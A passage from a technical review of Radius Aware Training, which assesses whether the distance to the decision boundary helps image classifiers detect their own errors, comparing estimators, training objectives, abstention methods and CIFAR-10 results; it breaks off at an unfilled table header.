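Some of these figures support the claim. RR-Fast detects errors about as well as RR-BS and is 14 times faster. DeepFool is ten times slower than RR-BS and has the same AUROC. RR-Fast is the obvious choice among these estimators for anyone who needs a score with every prediction.

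The two best results, however, came from searches that take a lot of computation. Moving from softmax confidence to RR-BS lowers AURC by 0.76, and moving from RR-BS to PGD lowers it by another 0.46. RR-BS therefore achieves less than two thirds of PGD's improvement in AURC, which Yan and Weng treat as their main measure. PGD also raises AUROC by 0.006 over RR-BS, compared with a difference of 0.021 between RR-BS and softmax confidence. FPR95 barely changes, from 13.7% with RR-BS to 13.5% with PGD.

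The AURC difference may nonetheless come from very few images. The network is 97.6% accurate, so about 8,000 test images contain about 190 errors. The rank formula in the first section implies that moving one of those errors from the top 1% of the ranking to the middle would lower AURC by 0.49 on this scale, which is more than the difference between RR-BS and its PGD version. The same move would raise AUROC by less than 0.003.

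The reported standard deviations, 0.19 for RR-BS and 0.08 for the PGD version, don't remove this doubt, because they describe three random splits of the same test images, and the splits share most of their errors. Precision likely helps somewhat, since both FAB and PGD improved AUROC as well as AURC, but one network with so few errors is too little evidence to show how much.

The comparison also doesn't directly measure how precise the estimates are. Nobody can compute the exact radii of a network this large, so the table shows how well each estimate detects errors. We have to infer from the strength of each search which estimates are closer to the true values.

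The speed comparison between RR-Fast and softmax confidence may also depend on a preprocessing step. Before computing softmax confidence, Yan and Weng shift the image slightly along a gradient, which requires a backward pass. If the 952 images per second include that step, plain softmax confidence would be faster.

### Errors lie closer to the boundary

Yan and Weng plotted the radii of correct and wrong predictions for three architectures and found that wrong predictions generally had smaller radii in all three. Two were convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet and a DenseNet (in which each layer receives the outputs of the layers before it). The third was a vision transformer (ViT) on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A ViT divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

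This agrees with the earlier finding by Mickisch and colleagues, who used DeepFool on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and suggested that distance might help to detect misclassified images. More than one research group has therefore found the pattern, and in more than one architecture.

Their explanation is that the training loss penalises wrong decisions, so training pushes the boundary towards misclassified images until it passes some of them, which are then classified correctly. The boundary ends up close to the images it hasn't yet passed. This fits their measurements, in which the distances of wrong predictions kept shrinking during training. The explanation applies directly only to training images, but they found no significant difference in distance between training and test images.

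Under standard training, correct predictions also moved closer to the boundary, even late in training, when accuracy had almost stopped changing. A radius threshold that works after 10 passes through the training data may therefore reject far too many predictions after 40, and a user would have to choose a new threshold for each trained network.

Even when correct and wrong predictions have different radius distributions, a small radius alone is weak evidence that a particular prediction is wrong, because correct predictions are much more common than errors. Suppose the RAT-trained network classifies 10,000 images, getting 9,760 right and 240 wrong. At the threshold where RR-BS catches 95% of the errors, it flags 228 of them, along with 13.7% of the correct predictions, or about 1,340 images. So even with a good AUROC of 0.96, about 85% of the flagged predictions are correct. That may be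 acceptable if a person can check the roughly 1,570 flagged images instead of all 10,000.

A larger average radius doesn't mean a more accurate network, either. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, compared image classifiers by the average distance from up to 5,000 correctly classified training images to the boundary. For most groups of networks, this average did not predict which networks did better on new images.

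They think the nearest boundary often lies in a direction irrelevant to the task. The border pixels of MNIST digits, for example, are always black in the training data, yet brightening them might flip a prediction. When they restricted the search to the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most, the average distance became predictive. They were comparing networks, but the same problem could affect error detection, which compares images within one network. A correct prediction might have a small radius only because it can be flipped by a change that no real image would contain.

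### Errors made with high confidence

The plots can't show whether the radius adds anything to softmax confidence. Yan and Weng's analysis of high-confidence predictions, mentioned in the first section, comes closer to answering this. As they raised the cutoff on the predicted probability, the AUROC of the radius fell less than that of the other scores. They conclude that the radius is less affected by overconfidence.

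The size of the drop in AUROC is poor evidence by itself. A score made of random numbers has an AUROC of about 0.5 at every cutoff, so it would show no drop. Selecting on softmax confidence also restricts the softmax scores to a narrow range, while the radii can still vary widely. A fair comparison therefore uses the AUROCs at the same cutoff.

Suppose three predictions exceed a cutoff of 0.99:

| Prediction | Softmax confidence | Radius |
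|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.999 | 0.0020 |
| Wrong | 0.995 | 0.0004 |
| Correct | 0.992 | 0.0011 |

Softmax confidence is higher than the error's for only one of the two correct predictions, so its AUROC is 0.5. The radius is larger than the error's for both, so its AUROC is 1. If this pattern held over many images, the radius would detect errors that softmax confidence misses. It still might not add anything to the full set of logits, because Kalita and Singh's condition requires a comparison at equal logits, which a cutoff on one probability doesn't provide.

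Few errors remain at high cutoffs, too, so the AUROC there is less certain.

### When the logit margin is enough

Even if the radius is a good score, the logit margin may rank images in nearly the same way. Ngnawé and colleagues found this in most of the 32 robustly trained networks they examined (19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100). For each network, they used FAB to estimate the radius of all 10,000 test images.

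To check FAB's distance estimates, they calculated the share of images that each network classified correctly with a radius above 8/255. If the estimates are accurate, this share should match the network's accuracy under a standard set of attacks limited to 8/255. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, so the estimates were accurate enough at that distance.

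They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the share of image pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

| Networks | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 networks | 0.68 to 0.82 | 84% to 91% |
| CIFAR-10, first exception | 0.43 | about 72% |
| CIFAR-10, second exception | 0.28 | 64% |
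| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | 0.74 to 0.85 | 87% to 93% |

Five ImageNet networks gave values between 0.63 and 0.78, although from only 1,000 images each.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest a reason for the agreement. The last layer of a classifier is linear, so the logit margin is roughly proportional to the distance from the boundary in that layer's input, which they call the feature space. If the earlier layers stretch distances towards the boundary by about the same factor for every image, the image closest to the boundary in pixels is also the closest in feature space. The first-order formula divides each image's margin by its gradient size, and in such a network these sizes are similar, so dividing by them barely changes the images' order.

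The two exceptions are especially relevant to radius-aware training because both come from training methods that Ngnawé and colleagues list as maximising the input-space margin directly. RAT also aims to change the radius, so it might weaken the link between radius and logit margin too. Two networks are not much evidence, but poor robustness doesn't explain the exceptions, since the network with a τ of 0.43 was among the most robust of the 19.

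The exceptions also show that a search isn't always necessary when agreement is weak. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the radius from the features, using 5,000 images whose radii they had already estimated. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 in one case and from 0.43 to 0.62 in the other. Once this network is trained, a user could rank new images by estimated radius without searching for the boundary.

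High agreement with the logit margin weakens the case for computing the radius, but doesn't eliminate it. At a τ of 0.75, the two measures rank one pair of images in eight differently. On Yan and Weng's network, the AUROC of RR-BS was 0.021 higher than that of softmax confidence, a net improvement in only about two pairs in a hundred. Two rankings that differ on one pair in eight could easily differ by that much in AUROC, but the differences could also bring no benefit to error detection.

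Ngnawé and colleagues wanted to find predictions that an attacker could flip. They caution that a score for finding these can't be used to determine whether a prediction is wrong, since an image near the boundary could be on either side of it. This is true of an individual image, but errors can still be more frequent near the boundary, as Yan and Weng found.

The networks in the two studies also differ. Most of the networks Ngnawé and colleagues examined still make a substantial share of their predictions correctly under changes of 8/255, or 0.031, whereas RAT uses an attack budget of 0.001. Yan and Weng don't report how closely the radius follows the logit margin in a RAT-trained network, and they leave the logit margin out of the scores they compare. It's therefore unclear whether their radius estimates improve on the logit margin, which is already available from a single forward pass.

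## Training objectives that treat right and wrong predictions differently

Neither adversarial training nor reverse adversarial training improved AUROC in Yan and Weng's ResNet-18 experiment. RAT combines them by applying one or the other to each training example, depending on whether the network currently classifies that example correctly.

### The RAT objective

Let ℓ(x, y) be the cross-entropy loss on an image x with true label y. RAT minimises

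$$L(x,y) = \ell(x,y) + \begin{cases} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y) & \text{if } \hat{y}(x) = y, \\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y) & \text{if } \hat{y}(x) \neq y. \end{cases}$$

The term ℓ(x, y) is the ordinary training loss on the unchanged image. RAT adds the loss on a changed copy, with equal weight. In the adversarial branch, where the network classifies x correctly, this is the copy with the highest loss within the attack budget. In the reverse branch, where the network misclassifies x, it is the copy with the lowest loss.

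Suppose the network mistakes a picture of a cat for a dog. Adversarial training would change the picture to further lower the probability the network assigns to "cat", then train the network to predict "cat". The reverse branch instead changes the picture to raise that probability slightly before the same training step. Both use the true label, which is available during training.

Reverse adversarial training applies the minimum to every example, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. An image on the wrong side of the boundary then adds little to the loss if some change within the budget would move it to the right side. Yan and Weng describe this as allowing the network to make mild mistakes. The training therefore does less to keep the boundary away from the data, which is consistent with the smaller radii they measured afterward.

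### One training step

Finding the exact maximum or minimum would be as hard as finding the exact radius, so Yan and Weng approximate both with a single FGSM step. On CIFAR-10, training proceeds as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 training images and blend them in pairs with Mixup (explained below).
2. Run the network on the blended images, compute the loss, and note which predictions are correct.
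3. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels.
4. Change every pixel value by ε = 0.001. The changed image is x + 0.001·sign(g) if the prediction was correct and x − 0.001·sign(g) if it was wrong.
5. Run the network on the changed images, add this loss to the loss from step 2, and adjust the weights to reduce the sum.

Adversarial training with the same recipe would differ only in step 4, using the plus sign for every image. The extra passes roughly double the computation of an ordinary training step.

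If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. But in the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 from the theory section, the median radius of wrong predictions was only 0.00017, about a sixth of the budget. Many misclassified images are therefore close enough to a boundary for the reverse branch to move them across it, if the true class is on the other side.

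Mixup trains the network on weighted averages of two images and of their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda) x_b, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda) y_b.$$

A blend might be 60% cat and 40% dog, in both its pixels and its label. The setting α controls how evenly the two images mix. Yan and Weng use α = 1 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which makes every mixing proportion λ between 0 and 1 equally likely, so one image supplies at least 90% of the blend a fifth of the time. They use α = 0.2 for ImageNet, which raises this to about two thirds of the time.

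Mixup makes the RAT rule ambiguous because a blended image has no single true label. If the network predicts "dog" for the blend above, we could count the prediction as wrong because cat has the larger share. We could also split the loss into a cat part and a dog part and choose a branch for each. The prediction for any blend of two different classes would then be wrong for at least one part, and with ten equally common classes, about 90% of random pairs combine different classes. The reverse branch would therefore operate throughout training under the second reading, but perhaps only occasionally under the first. Yan and Weng do not specify which they used.

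The rest of the training recipe is ordinary but long. Training takes 500 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 360 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it starts from a network that others have already trained and continues for 80 passes.

### What happens to a wrong example

A linear classifier with two classes shows what the objective does. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the output be w·x + b, with the classifier predicting +1 when the output is positive. The signed score s = y(w·x + b) is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. In this setting, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−s)).

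Changing each pixel by at most ε can shift s by at most ε‖w‖₁. If this maximum shift is 0.5 at ε = 0.001, then ‖w‖₁ = 500 and the radius of an example is |s|/500. The adversarial branch lowers s by 0.5 before computing the loss, and the reverse branch raises it by 0.5.

| Example | Signed score s | Radius | Loss on the clean input | Loss on the changed input | Pull from the changed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
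| Right | 2 | 0.004 | 0.127 | 0.201 | 0.18 |
| Slightly wrong | −0.3 | 0.0006 | 0.854 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| Badly wrong | −3 | 0.006 | 3.049 | 2.579 | 0.92 |

The pull is the rate at which the loss falls as s rises. It measures how strongly training pushes an example towards the correct side of the boundary or, if the example is already there, further from the boundary. The pull lies between 0 and 1 for each of the two loss terms.

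All the pulls are positive, so RAT still trains the model to correct its mistakes. The reverse branch only makes the pull weaker than under adversarial training. Including the pull from the clean input, the total for the slightly wrong example is 1.02 under RAT and 1.26 under adversarial training, a reduction of 19%. For the badly wrong example, the totals are 1.88 and 1.92, a reduction of 2%. The two methods are identical on the correct example.

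RAT therefore differs from adversarial training mainly on errors that are already near the boundary. But a radius score would miss the badly wrong example, because its radius of 0.006 is larger than the correct example's 0.004. RAT pulls the badly wrong example towards the boundary, but adversarial training pulls it almost as hard, and ordinary training also pulls it in that direction.

The objective also doesn't hold a wrong example near the boundary if the network can correct it. Once s becomes positive, the example counts as correct and the adversarial branch applies. The pull from the changed input then rises from 0.38 to 0.62, which moves the example further into the correct region. If RAT leaves errors near the boundary, they must be examples that the network can't correct without doing too much worse on others.

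The loss on the changed input also jumps from 0.474 to 0.974 when s rises past zero and the loss switches branches. Moving a barely wrong example to any signed score between 0 and 0.5 therefore raises its total loss, even though the example is then classified correctly. This probably matters little in practice, because training follows the slope of the loss, and the slope pushes the score up on both sides of the jump.

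The example also shows how the two branches could change the radii. When a prediction is correct, the adversarial branch shifts the score to s − ε‖w‖₁, so training can reduce the loss by making ‖w‖₁ smaller. When a prediction is wrong, the reverse branch shifts the score to s + ε‖w‖₁, so training can reduce the loss by making ‖w‖₁ larger. Since the radius is |s|/‖w‖₁, the adversarial branch favours larger radii at a given score and the reverse branch favours smaller ones.

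A linear classifier can't satisfy both demands because ‖w‖₁ is the same for every input, but a deep network's gradient size varies from image to image. The network can therefore satisfy both by having small gradients around images it classifies correctly and large ones around images it gets wrong. As the theory section explained, the radius can add information beyond the logits only if the gradients differ in this way. Unlike ordinary training, RAT has a term that encourages this difference.

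The difference must also carry over to new images. A new image has no label, so the steepness of the network's gradient can't depend directly on whether the prediction is wrong. The network has to learn features that errors share and have steep gradients in regions where predictions are often wrong. If it does, it could also lower its softmax confidence in those regions, and RAT would then improve both scores.

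With more than two classes, the reverse branch may not shrink the radius of a wrong prediction. The branch makes the true class easier to reach, but the radius is the distance to the nearest other class. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog and "fox" is the nearest alternative, moving the cat boundary closer doesn't change the radius until "cat" becomes nearer than "fox".

### When almost every training example is right

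The reverse branch applies only to training examples the network gets wrong, and large networks can fit nearly all their training data. Yan and Weng do not report how often each branch applied, so what follows is inference from the objective.

Before training, a network with ten classes predicts at chance and gets about 90% of its examples wrong, so RAT starts as mostly reverse adversarial training. As accuracy rises, more examples move to the adversarial branch. If the network eventually classifies 99.5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images correctly, the reverse branch applies to only 250 of them, an average of fewer than one per batch of 128, and RAT is almost the same as adversarial training.

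Mixup counteracts this. No network can reliably tell which image has the larger share in a nearly even blend, so some examples stay wrong however long training lasts. On CIFAR-10, these blends may make up most of the examples that the reverse branch acts on late in training. But a blend of a cat and a dog is ambiguous because it averages two pictures, whereas a test image may be hard because the cat is small or partly hidden, so steep gradients around blends may not carry over to hard photographs.

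On ImageNet, the network probably keeps getting many training images wrong even without much blending. If RAT works because it treats misclassified examples separately, we would expect it to have more effect there than on CIFAR-10.

An experimenter could easily test this reasoning by recording how often each branch applies, and by training with and without Mixup. They could also judge each training image with a network that hasn't trained on it. Errors would then be about as common as on the test set, so the reverse branch would keep operating. These experiments would show whether RAT depends on its rule for wrong examples or gets most of its effect from adversarial training with a tiny budget.

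### Abstaining near the boundary

Years before RAT, researchers in adversarial robustness had used a small radius as a reason to withhold a prediction. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) proposed that a classifier under attack doesn't need to find the right answer if it can abstain. For example, a self-driving car that is unsure about an object could stop or hand control to a person.

One simple method takes an adversarially trained network and abstains whenever the radius is at most a threshold γ. In practice, it runs a PGD attack with budget γ on each new image and abstains if the prediction changes. Most ordinary images should be far from a robust network's decision boundary, while an attacked image has usually only just crossed it.

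They also prove that the threshold γ limits which images an attacker can exploit. An image's signed distance to the boundary is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can change this signed distance by at most ε. To produce a wrong answer that the network doesn't withhold, the attacker has to push the image more than γ into a wrong region. So the attack can only succeed on images whose signed distance started below ε − γ. When γ equals ε, those are the images that the network already got wrong.

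Laidlaw and Feizi's goal was to protect against attacks, but they also reported how the rule performed on unchanged CIFAR-10 images. These results in effect test whether the radius can detect errors.

| Rule | Correct answers | Abstentions | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Abstain up to 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 10.0% |
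| Abstain up to 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| Learned abstention | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 2.6% |

At a threshold of 4/255, the rule rejects 69% of the errors and 18% of the correct predictions. At 8/255, it rejects 89% and 36%, respectively. Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.81. The radius clearly carries information about errors in this network, but without a comparison we can't tell whether softmax confidence would have done as well.

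The network is also much less accurate than the ones Yan and Weng trained. Laidlaw and Feizi used a budget of 8/255 in training, about 31 times RAT's, and adversarial training at budgets of this size usually lowers accuracy. A small budget is one way to avoid this loss, but it also means that RAT isn't a defence against attacks of the size this literature usually considers.

The last row of the table comes from their second method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), which gives the network an extra output class meaning "abstain". On an attacked training image, the loss is low if the network assigns high probability to either the true class or the abstain class. One version is

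$$-\log(p_y + p_a),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class and $p_a$ that of abstaining. Suppose that the network gives the true class only 0.1. Ordinary adversarial training would count a loss of 2.30. If the abstain class gets 0.6, CARL counts 0.36. The network can thus reduce its loss on a difficult image without learning to classify it. CARL keeps a normal cross-entropy term on unchanged images, so that abstaining on everything isn't the best solution.

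CARL and the 4/255 threshold abstain equally often, but CARL gives about a quarter as many wrong answers on unchanged images. CARL does worse under attack at these settings. Attackers could produce an accepted wrong answer on 35.8% of images with CARL and 29.2% with the threshold. The result on unchanged images still shows that distance to the boundary can be a weaker signal of error than one that a network learns directly. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that a single threshold may not suit all parts of the input space. The narrow and wide pairs of classes in the theory section are an example of this.

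### Penalising errors that resist change

Abstaining near the boundary does not detect a network's robust errors, so the next step is to train the network to make fewer of them. Merkli, Bielik and colleagues did this in *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy* (2022), three years before RAT. The paper also circulated as *Avoiding Robust Misclassifications*.

They start from two quantities. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network is right and stays right under every change within the budget. Robust inaccuracy is the share on which it is wrong and stays wrong. In terms of the radius,

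$$A = P(\hat{y}(x) = y \text{ and } r(x) > \varepsilon), \qquad I = P(\hat{y}(x) \neq y \text{ and } r(x) > \varepsilon).$$

This formula counts an error as fragile if a change turns it into a different error. Robust training usually aims only to raise A. Merkli and colleagues point out that the resulting networks are often robust and wrong on many inputs, which gives users a false sense of safety. Their training aims to raise A and lower I together.

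If a network is robust mainly where it is accurate, then robustness becomes a reason to trust it. Accordingly, their system abstains when a prediction isn't robust. This is the threshold rule from the first section, with the radius as the score and ε as the threshold. The error rate among accepted predictions is I/(A + I). Invented figures for 1,000 images, of which the network gets 900 right, show why both quantities matter:

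| Training | Robust and right | Robust and wrong | Error rate among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 600 | 60 | 9.1% |
| Raises robust accuracy only | 800 | 90 | 10.1% |
| Also penalises robust inaccuracy | 780 | 30 | 3.7% |

Training for robust accuracy alone lets the system accept many more predictions, but slightly more of them are wrong. Penalising robust inaccuracy removes 60 errors but loses 20 correct predictions.

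RAT has the same purpose, but robust inaccuracy depends on a single threshold, ε. An error with a radius just above ε counts the same as one with a radius ten times larger, and an error with a radius below ε doesn't count at all. An error therefore stops counting once any other class is close enough to the image, even if that class is also wrong. RAT has no such cutoff and always pulls misclassified examples towards the true class.

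When the robust network abstains, Merkli and colleagues send the input to a second network with high ordinary accuracy instead of to a person. This is a compositional architecture, in which a selection rule sends each input to one of several models. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) traces the idea to a system in which a selection model chooses between a network with high certified accuracy and one with high ordinary accuracy. With abstention as the selection rule, the robust network answers only when its prediction is robust.

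Suppose the robust network accepts 90 of 100 images and classifies 89 of them correctly, and the accurate network classifies 9 of the other 10 correctly. Together they classify 98 correctly. The image that the robust network accepts but misclassifies never reaches the accurate network, so each reduction in robust inaccuracy gives the accurate network another chance to classify an image correctly.

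Merkli and colleagues tested the approach on four models and four datasets. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255, about four times RAT's budget, it raised the robust accuracy of an existing model from 26.2% to 87.8%. Ordinary accuracy, which usually falls when robustness improves, rose slightly from 97.8% to 98.0%.

It is weaker evidence about error detection. The system is wrong on only 2% of images, so even if all those errors were robust, they would make up only about 2% of its robust predictions. We therefore can't tell from the two accuracy figures whether the radius identifies the remaining errors. We would need both I and A, and preferably the ranking of all predictions by radius.

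Later work on abstention under attack has focused on defining the penalties more carefully. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) penalizes rejecting inputs that differ only slightly from ordinary ones, because a useful system should answer them. Its method reduced the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3%, under both attacks used in training and new ones.

Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2025), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, ask which training losses are suitable for a classifier that can abstain under attack, beginning with linear classifiers. They call a loss calibrated if minimising it also minimises the objective the user cares about, a sense unrelated to the calibration of confidence scores. Yan and Weng give no comparable proof that minimising the RAT loss improves AUROC or AURC, so the case for RAT rests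 on experiments.

### Three other ways to treat difficult examples

Other researchers have tried to make networks more robust by changing how they train on difficult examples. They disagree about whether these examples need gentler or harsher treatment.

*Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (Zhou, Yang and Wu, 2023) uses both adversaries and anti-adversaries, as RAT does. An anti-adversary is a training image changed within the budget to lower the loss, as in reverse adversarial training. A small additional network sets how much weight each direction of change gets, whereas RAT chooses the direction by whether the prediction is correct. The network bases the weights on six properties of the example, including its loss, its margin and how common its class is. It learns to set them so that the classifier does better on a separate set of 300 correctly labelled images per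 class.

When Zhou, Yang and Wu gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, their method learned to change most of the mislabelled images in ways that lowered the loss. Making those images harder would only have strengthened the influence of the wrong labels. RAT would probably treat many of them the same way, because it counts a prediction of "cat" as wrong when the label is "dog", even if the image shows a cat.

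Zhou, Yang and Wu applied more adversarial changes to classes that are hard to learn than to easy ones. RAT would instead use the reverse branch more for hard classes, because they contain more of the errors. The methods may differ here because Zhou, Yang and Wu want hard classes to be as robust as easy ones, while RAT is meant to leave errors fragile.

Their experiments give the clearest evidence that the direction of change can matter. With one direction and one budget for every image, 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images were either already misclassified or vulnerable to an attack of 8/255. Varying only the budgets reduced this to 51.9%, varying only the directions reduced it to 28.7%, and varying both reduced it to 29.3%. The best rival method had 49.3%. However, the attacks used only ten steps, so a stronger attack might find more failures. The measure also combines ordinary errors with vulnerable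 correct predictions, so it doesn't show whether the network's errors became easier to detect.

Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, also use a milder loss for uncertain examples, but in a different setting. A smoothed classifier takes a vote among its predictions on many copies of an image with random noise added, which makes it possible to prove that small changes to the image can't alter the outcome. During training, the method measures confidence as the share of noisy copies that the network classifies correctly. It applies a worst-case loss to high-confidence examples, and for the others it keeps only the noisy copies with the lowest losses. This resembles RAT's two branches, but the transition is gradual and doesn't depend on a single correct or wrong prediction. The method improved certified robustness over earlier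 training methods.

MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou et al., 2020), takes the opposite approach. It adds a penalty when the network's output on an attacked image differs from its output on the original, and multiplies that penalty by one minus the probability the network assigns to the true class. In the linear example above, the multiplier is 0.12 for the correct example with s = 2 and 0.95 for the badly wrong one with s = −3, so MART weights the penalty about eight times as heavily on the wrong example.

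That makes sense if the network eventually learns the right answer, because the answer will then be robust. If the prediction stays wrong, the same penalty pushes the network towards a robust error. MART also trains the network to classify the attacked image correctly, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. RAT's reverse branch is meant to avoid robust errors, which are a risk for error detection.

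In their work on MART, Wang, Zou and colleagues found that how they attacked misclassified training examples had little influence on final robustness, while the loss they applied to those examples had a large influence. This bears on RAT's central choice, which is to change how training alters misclassified images and leave the loss function the same. But the finding covers stronger and weaker attacks, not changes that make an image easier to classify. The same change in training can also affect robustness and error detection differently.

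### How much of RAT is new

Yan and Weng write that, to their knowledge, nobody had explored the robust radius as a confidence score in misclassification detection. This is defensible for the research community that uses the term "misclassification detection" and compares scores by AUROC, FPR95 and AURC, but the idea itself is older. Laidlaw and Feizi withheld predictions with a small radius in 2019 and reported how many ordinary errors remained. Mickisch and colleagues suggested using the distance to the boundary in the same way in 2020.

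The training idea also has precedents. Merkli and colleagues trained networks to be robust on inputs they classify correctly and not on those they misclassify, then had them abstain when a prediction wasn't robust. Zhou, Yang and Wu combined changes that raise the loss with changes that lower it in one training method, and believed they were the first to do so. Yan and Weng cite MART and note that most earlier work used misclassified examples to improve attacks and defences, but they cite none of these three papers.

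RAT adds a more specific method, in which the treatment of right and wrong predictions differs only in the sign of one FGSM step. It therefore needs no second network or separately learned weights. Its perturbation budget is small enough to suit a classifier that nobody is attacking. RR-Fast makes it practical to compute the radius for every prediction, which a PGD attack on each image does not. The experiments also measure error detection directly and compare the radius with scores designed for that purpose. They don't include CARL or a penalty on robust inaccuracy, so they can't show whether RAT's rule for wrong examples works better than these older alternatives.

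## Controlled experiments with Radius Aware Training

Yan and Weng tested RAT on five combinations of network and dataset. For both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained a ResNet110, a narrow network with 110 layers, and a WideResNet-28, which has 28 much wider layers. For ImageNet, they used a ResNet50. They compared each RAT network with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture.

They set aside a random fifth of the test images for tuning and measured error detection on the rest, 8,000 images for each CIFAR dataset and 40,000 for ImageNet. They repeated this for three random splits and averaged the results. They tuned each score by choosing the setting with the lowest AURC. For the radius, that setting is the softmax temperature. For softmax confidence, it is the size of the small shift they apply to the image beforehand, so these experiments use a tuned version of softmax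 confidence instead of the plain score.

They also compared RAT with three other confidence scores and three other training methods. The scores are ODIN, DOCTOR and RelU. RelU needs a separate uncertainty estimator, which they trained on half of the tuning images. The training methods are Mixup, its variant RegMixup, and OpenMix, which Zhu (2023) proposed in *OpenMix* specifically for error detection. Unlike RAT, OpenMix needs extra images, 300,000 for the CIFAR datasets and 1.8 million for ImageNet.

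The comparison with other scores is flawed because Yan and Weng computed ODIN, DOCTOR and RelU only on ordinary networks, but softmax confidence on both ordinary and RAT networks. When they compare the radius on a RAT network with ODIN on an ordinary one, both the network and the score differ. ODIN might also have improved on a RAT network, as softmax confidence did.

### Large gains on CIFAR-10

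| Network | Training and score | AUROC | FPR95 | AURC × 1,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | Standard, softmax confidence | 0.9238 | 38.21% | 5.09 | 96.40% |
| ResNet110 | RAT, radius (RR-BS) | 0.9480 | 16.59% | 3.60 | 95.68% |
| ResNet110 | RAT, softmax confidence | 0.9412 | 19.90% | 3.77 | 95.68% |
| ResNet110 | OpenMix | 0.9208 | 28.84% | 5.96 | 95.39% |
| WideResNet-28 | Standard, softmax confidence | 0.8980 | 58.73% | 4.43 | 97.55% |
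| WideResNet-28 | RAT, radius (RR-BS) | 0.9585 | 13.68% | 1.60 | 97.60% |
| WideResNet-28 | RAT, softmax confidence | 0.9373 | 33.76% | 2.36 | 97.60% |
| WideResNet-28 | OpenMix | 0.9548 | 12.22% | 2.01 | 97.12% |

RAT with the radius detects errors much better than ordinary training with softmax confidence on both networks. Suppose the ResNet110 classifies 10,000 images, and a user wants to catch 95% of its errors by having a person check every flagged image. With ordinary training and softmax confidence, the system flags 342 errors and about 3,680 correct predictions, so the person checks about 4,000 images. With RAT and the radius, it flags 410 errors and about 1,590 correct predictions, so the person checks about 2,000. The error rate among the unchecked predictions is about 0.3% in both cases.

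In the paper's abstract, Yan and Weng claim reductions of up to 29.3% in AURC and 21.62% in FPR95 compared with previous methods. Both figures come from this network and use softmax confidence on the ordinary network as the previous method. AURC fell from 5.09 to 3.60, a relative reduction of 29.3%. FPR95 fell from 38.21% to 16.59%, which is 21.62 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 57%. Compared with OpenMix on the same architecture, the reductions are 40% in AURC and 12 percentage points in FPR95.

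"Up to" is also inaccurate, because the gains on the WideResNet were larger. There, RAT with the radius reduced AURC by 64% and FPR95 by 45 percentage points compared with softmax confidence. The main text reports a 45.98% reduction in AURC compared with the best rival score, ODIN on the WideResNet, which had an AURC of 3.48. But 45.98% is the share of the AURC that remained (1.60 divided by 3.48). The actual reduction was 54%, so Yan and Weng understate their CIFAR-10 results here too.

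They also write that RAT improves error detection without a loss of performance. This is true of the WideResNet, whose accuracy hardly changed. But the ResNet110's accuracy fell by 0.72 percentage points, which raised its errors from 360 to 432 in 10,000 images, an increase of a fifth.

As Jaeger and colleagues warned, additional errors can make detection look better if they are easy to detect. But even if all 72 additional errors scored below every correct prediction, and the other 360 were as hard to detect as before, AUROC would rise only from 0.924 to 0.937. With RAT it was 0.941 for softmax confidence and 0.948 for the radius, so the additional errors can't explain the whole improvement. AURC gets worse with each additional error, even an easy one, so its improvement is more convincing.

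### How much of the gain comes from the radius

RAT changes how the network learns, and a user can then rank its predictions by either radius or softmax confidence. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, Yan and Weng report the radius on an ordinarily trained network as well. If that is the same ordinary network as in the table above, we have all four combinations:

| Training | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, radius | AURC × 1,000, softmax confidence | AURC × 1,000, radius |
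|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8980 | 0.9261 | 4.43 | 4.08 |
| RAT | 0.9373 | 0.9585 | 2.36 | 1.60 |

Using the radius and retraining with RAT both help, but retraining helps more. Using the radius without retraining raises AUROC by 0.028 and lowers AURC by only 0.35. Retraining with RAT while keeping softmax confidence raises AUROC by 0.039 and lowers AURC by 2.07, nearly three quarters of the 2.83 reduction from making both changes.

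For someone who can't retrain a network, the choice of score is less clear than Yan and Weng suggest. On the ordinary WideResNet, ODIN has a better AURC than the radius (3.48 against 4.08, where lower is better) but a worse AUROC (0.913 against 0.926).

The results on CIFAR-100 make the radius look less important:

| Network | Training and score | AUROC | FPR95 | AURC × 1,000 | Accuracy |
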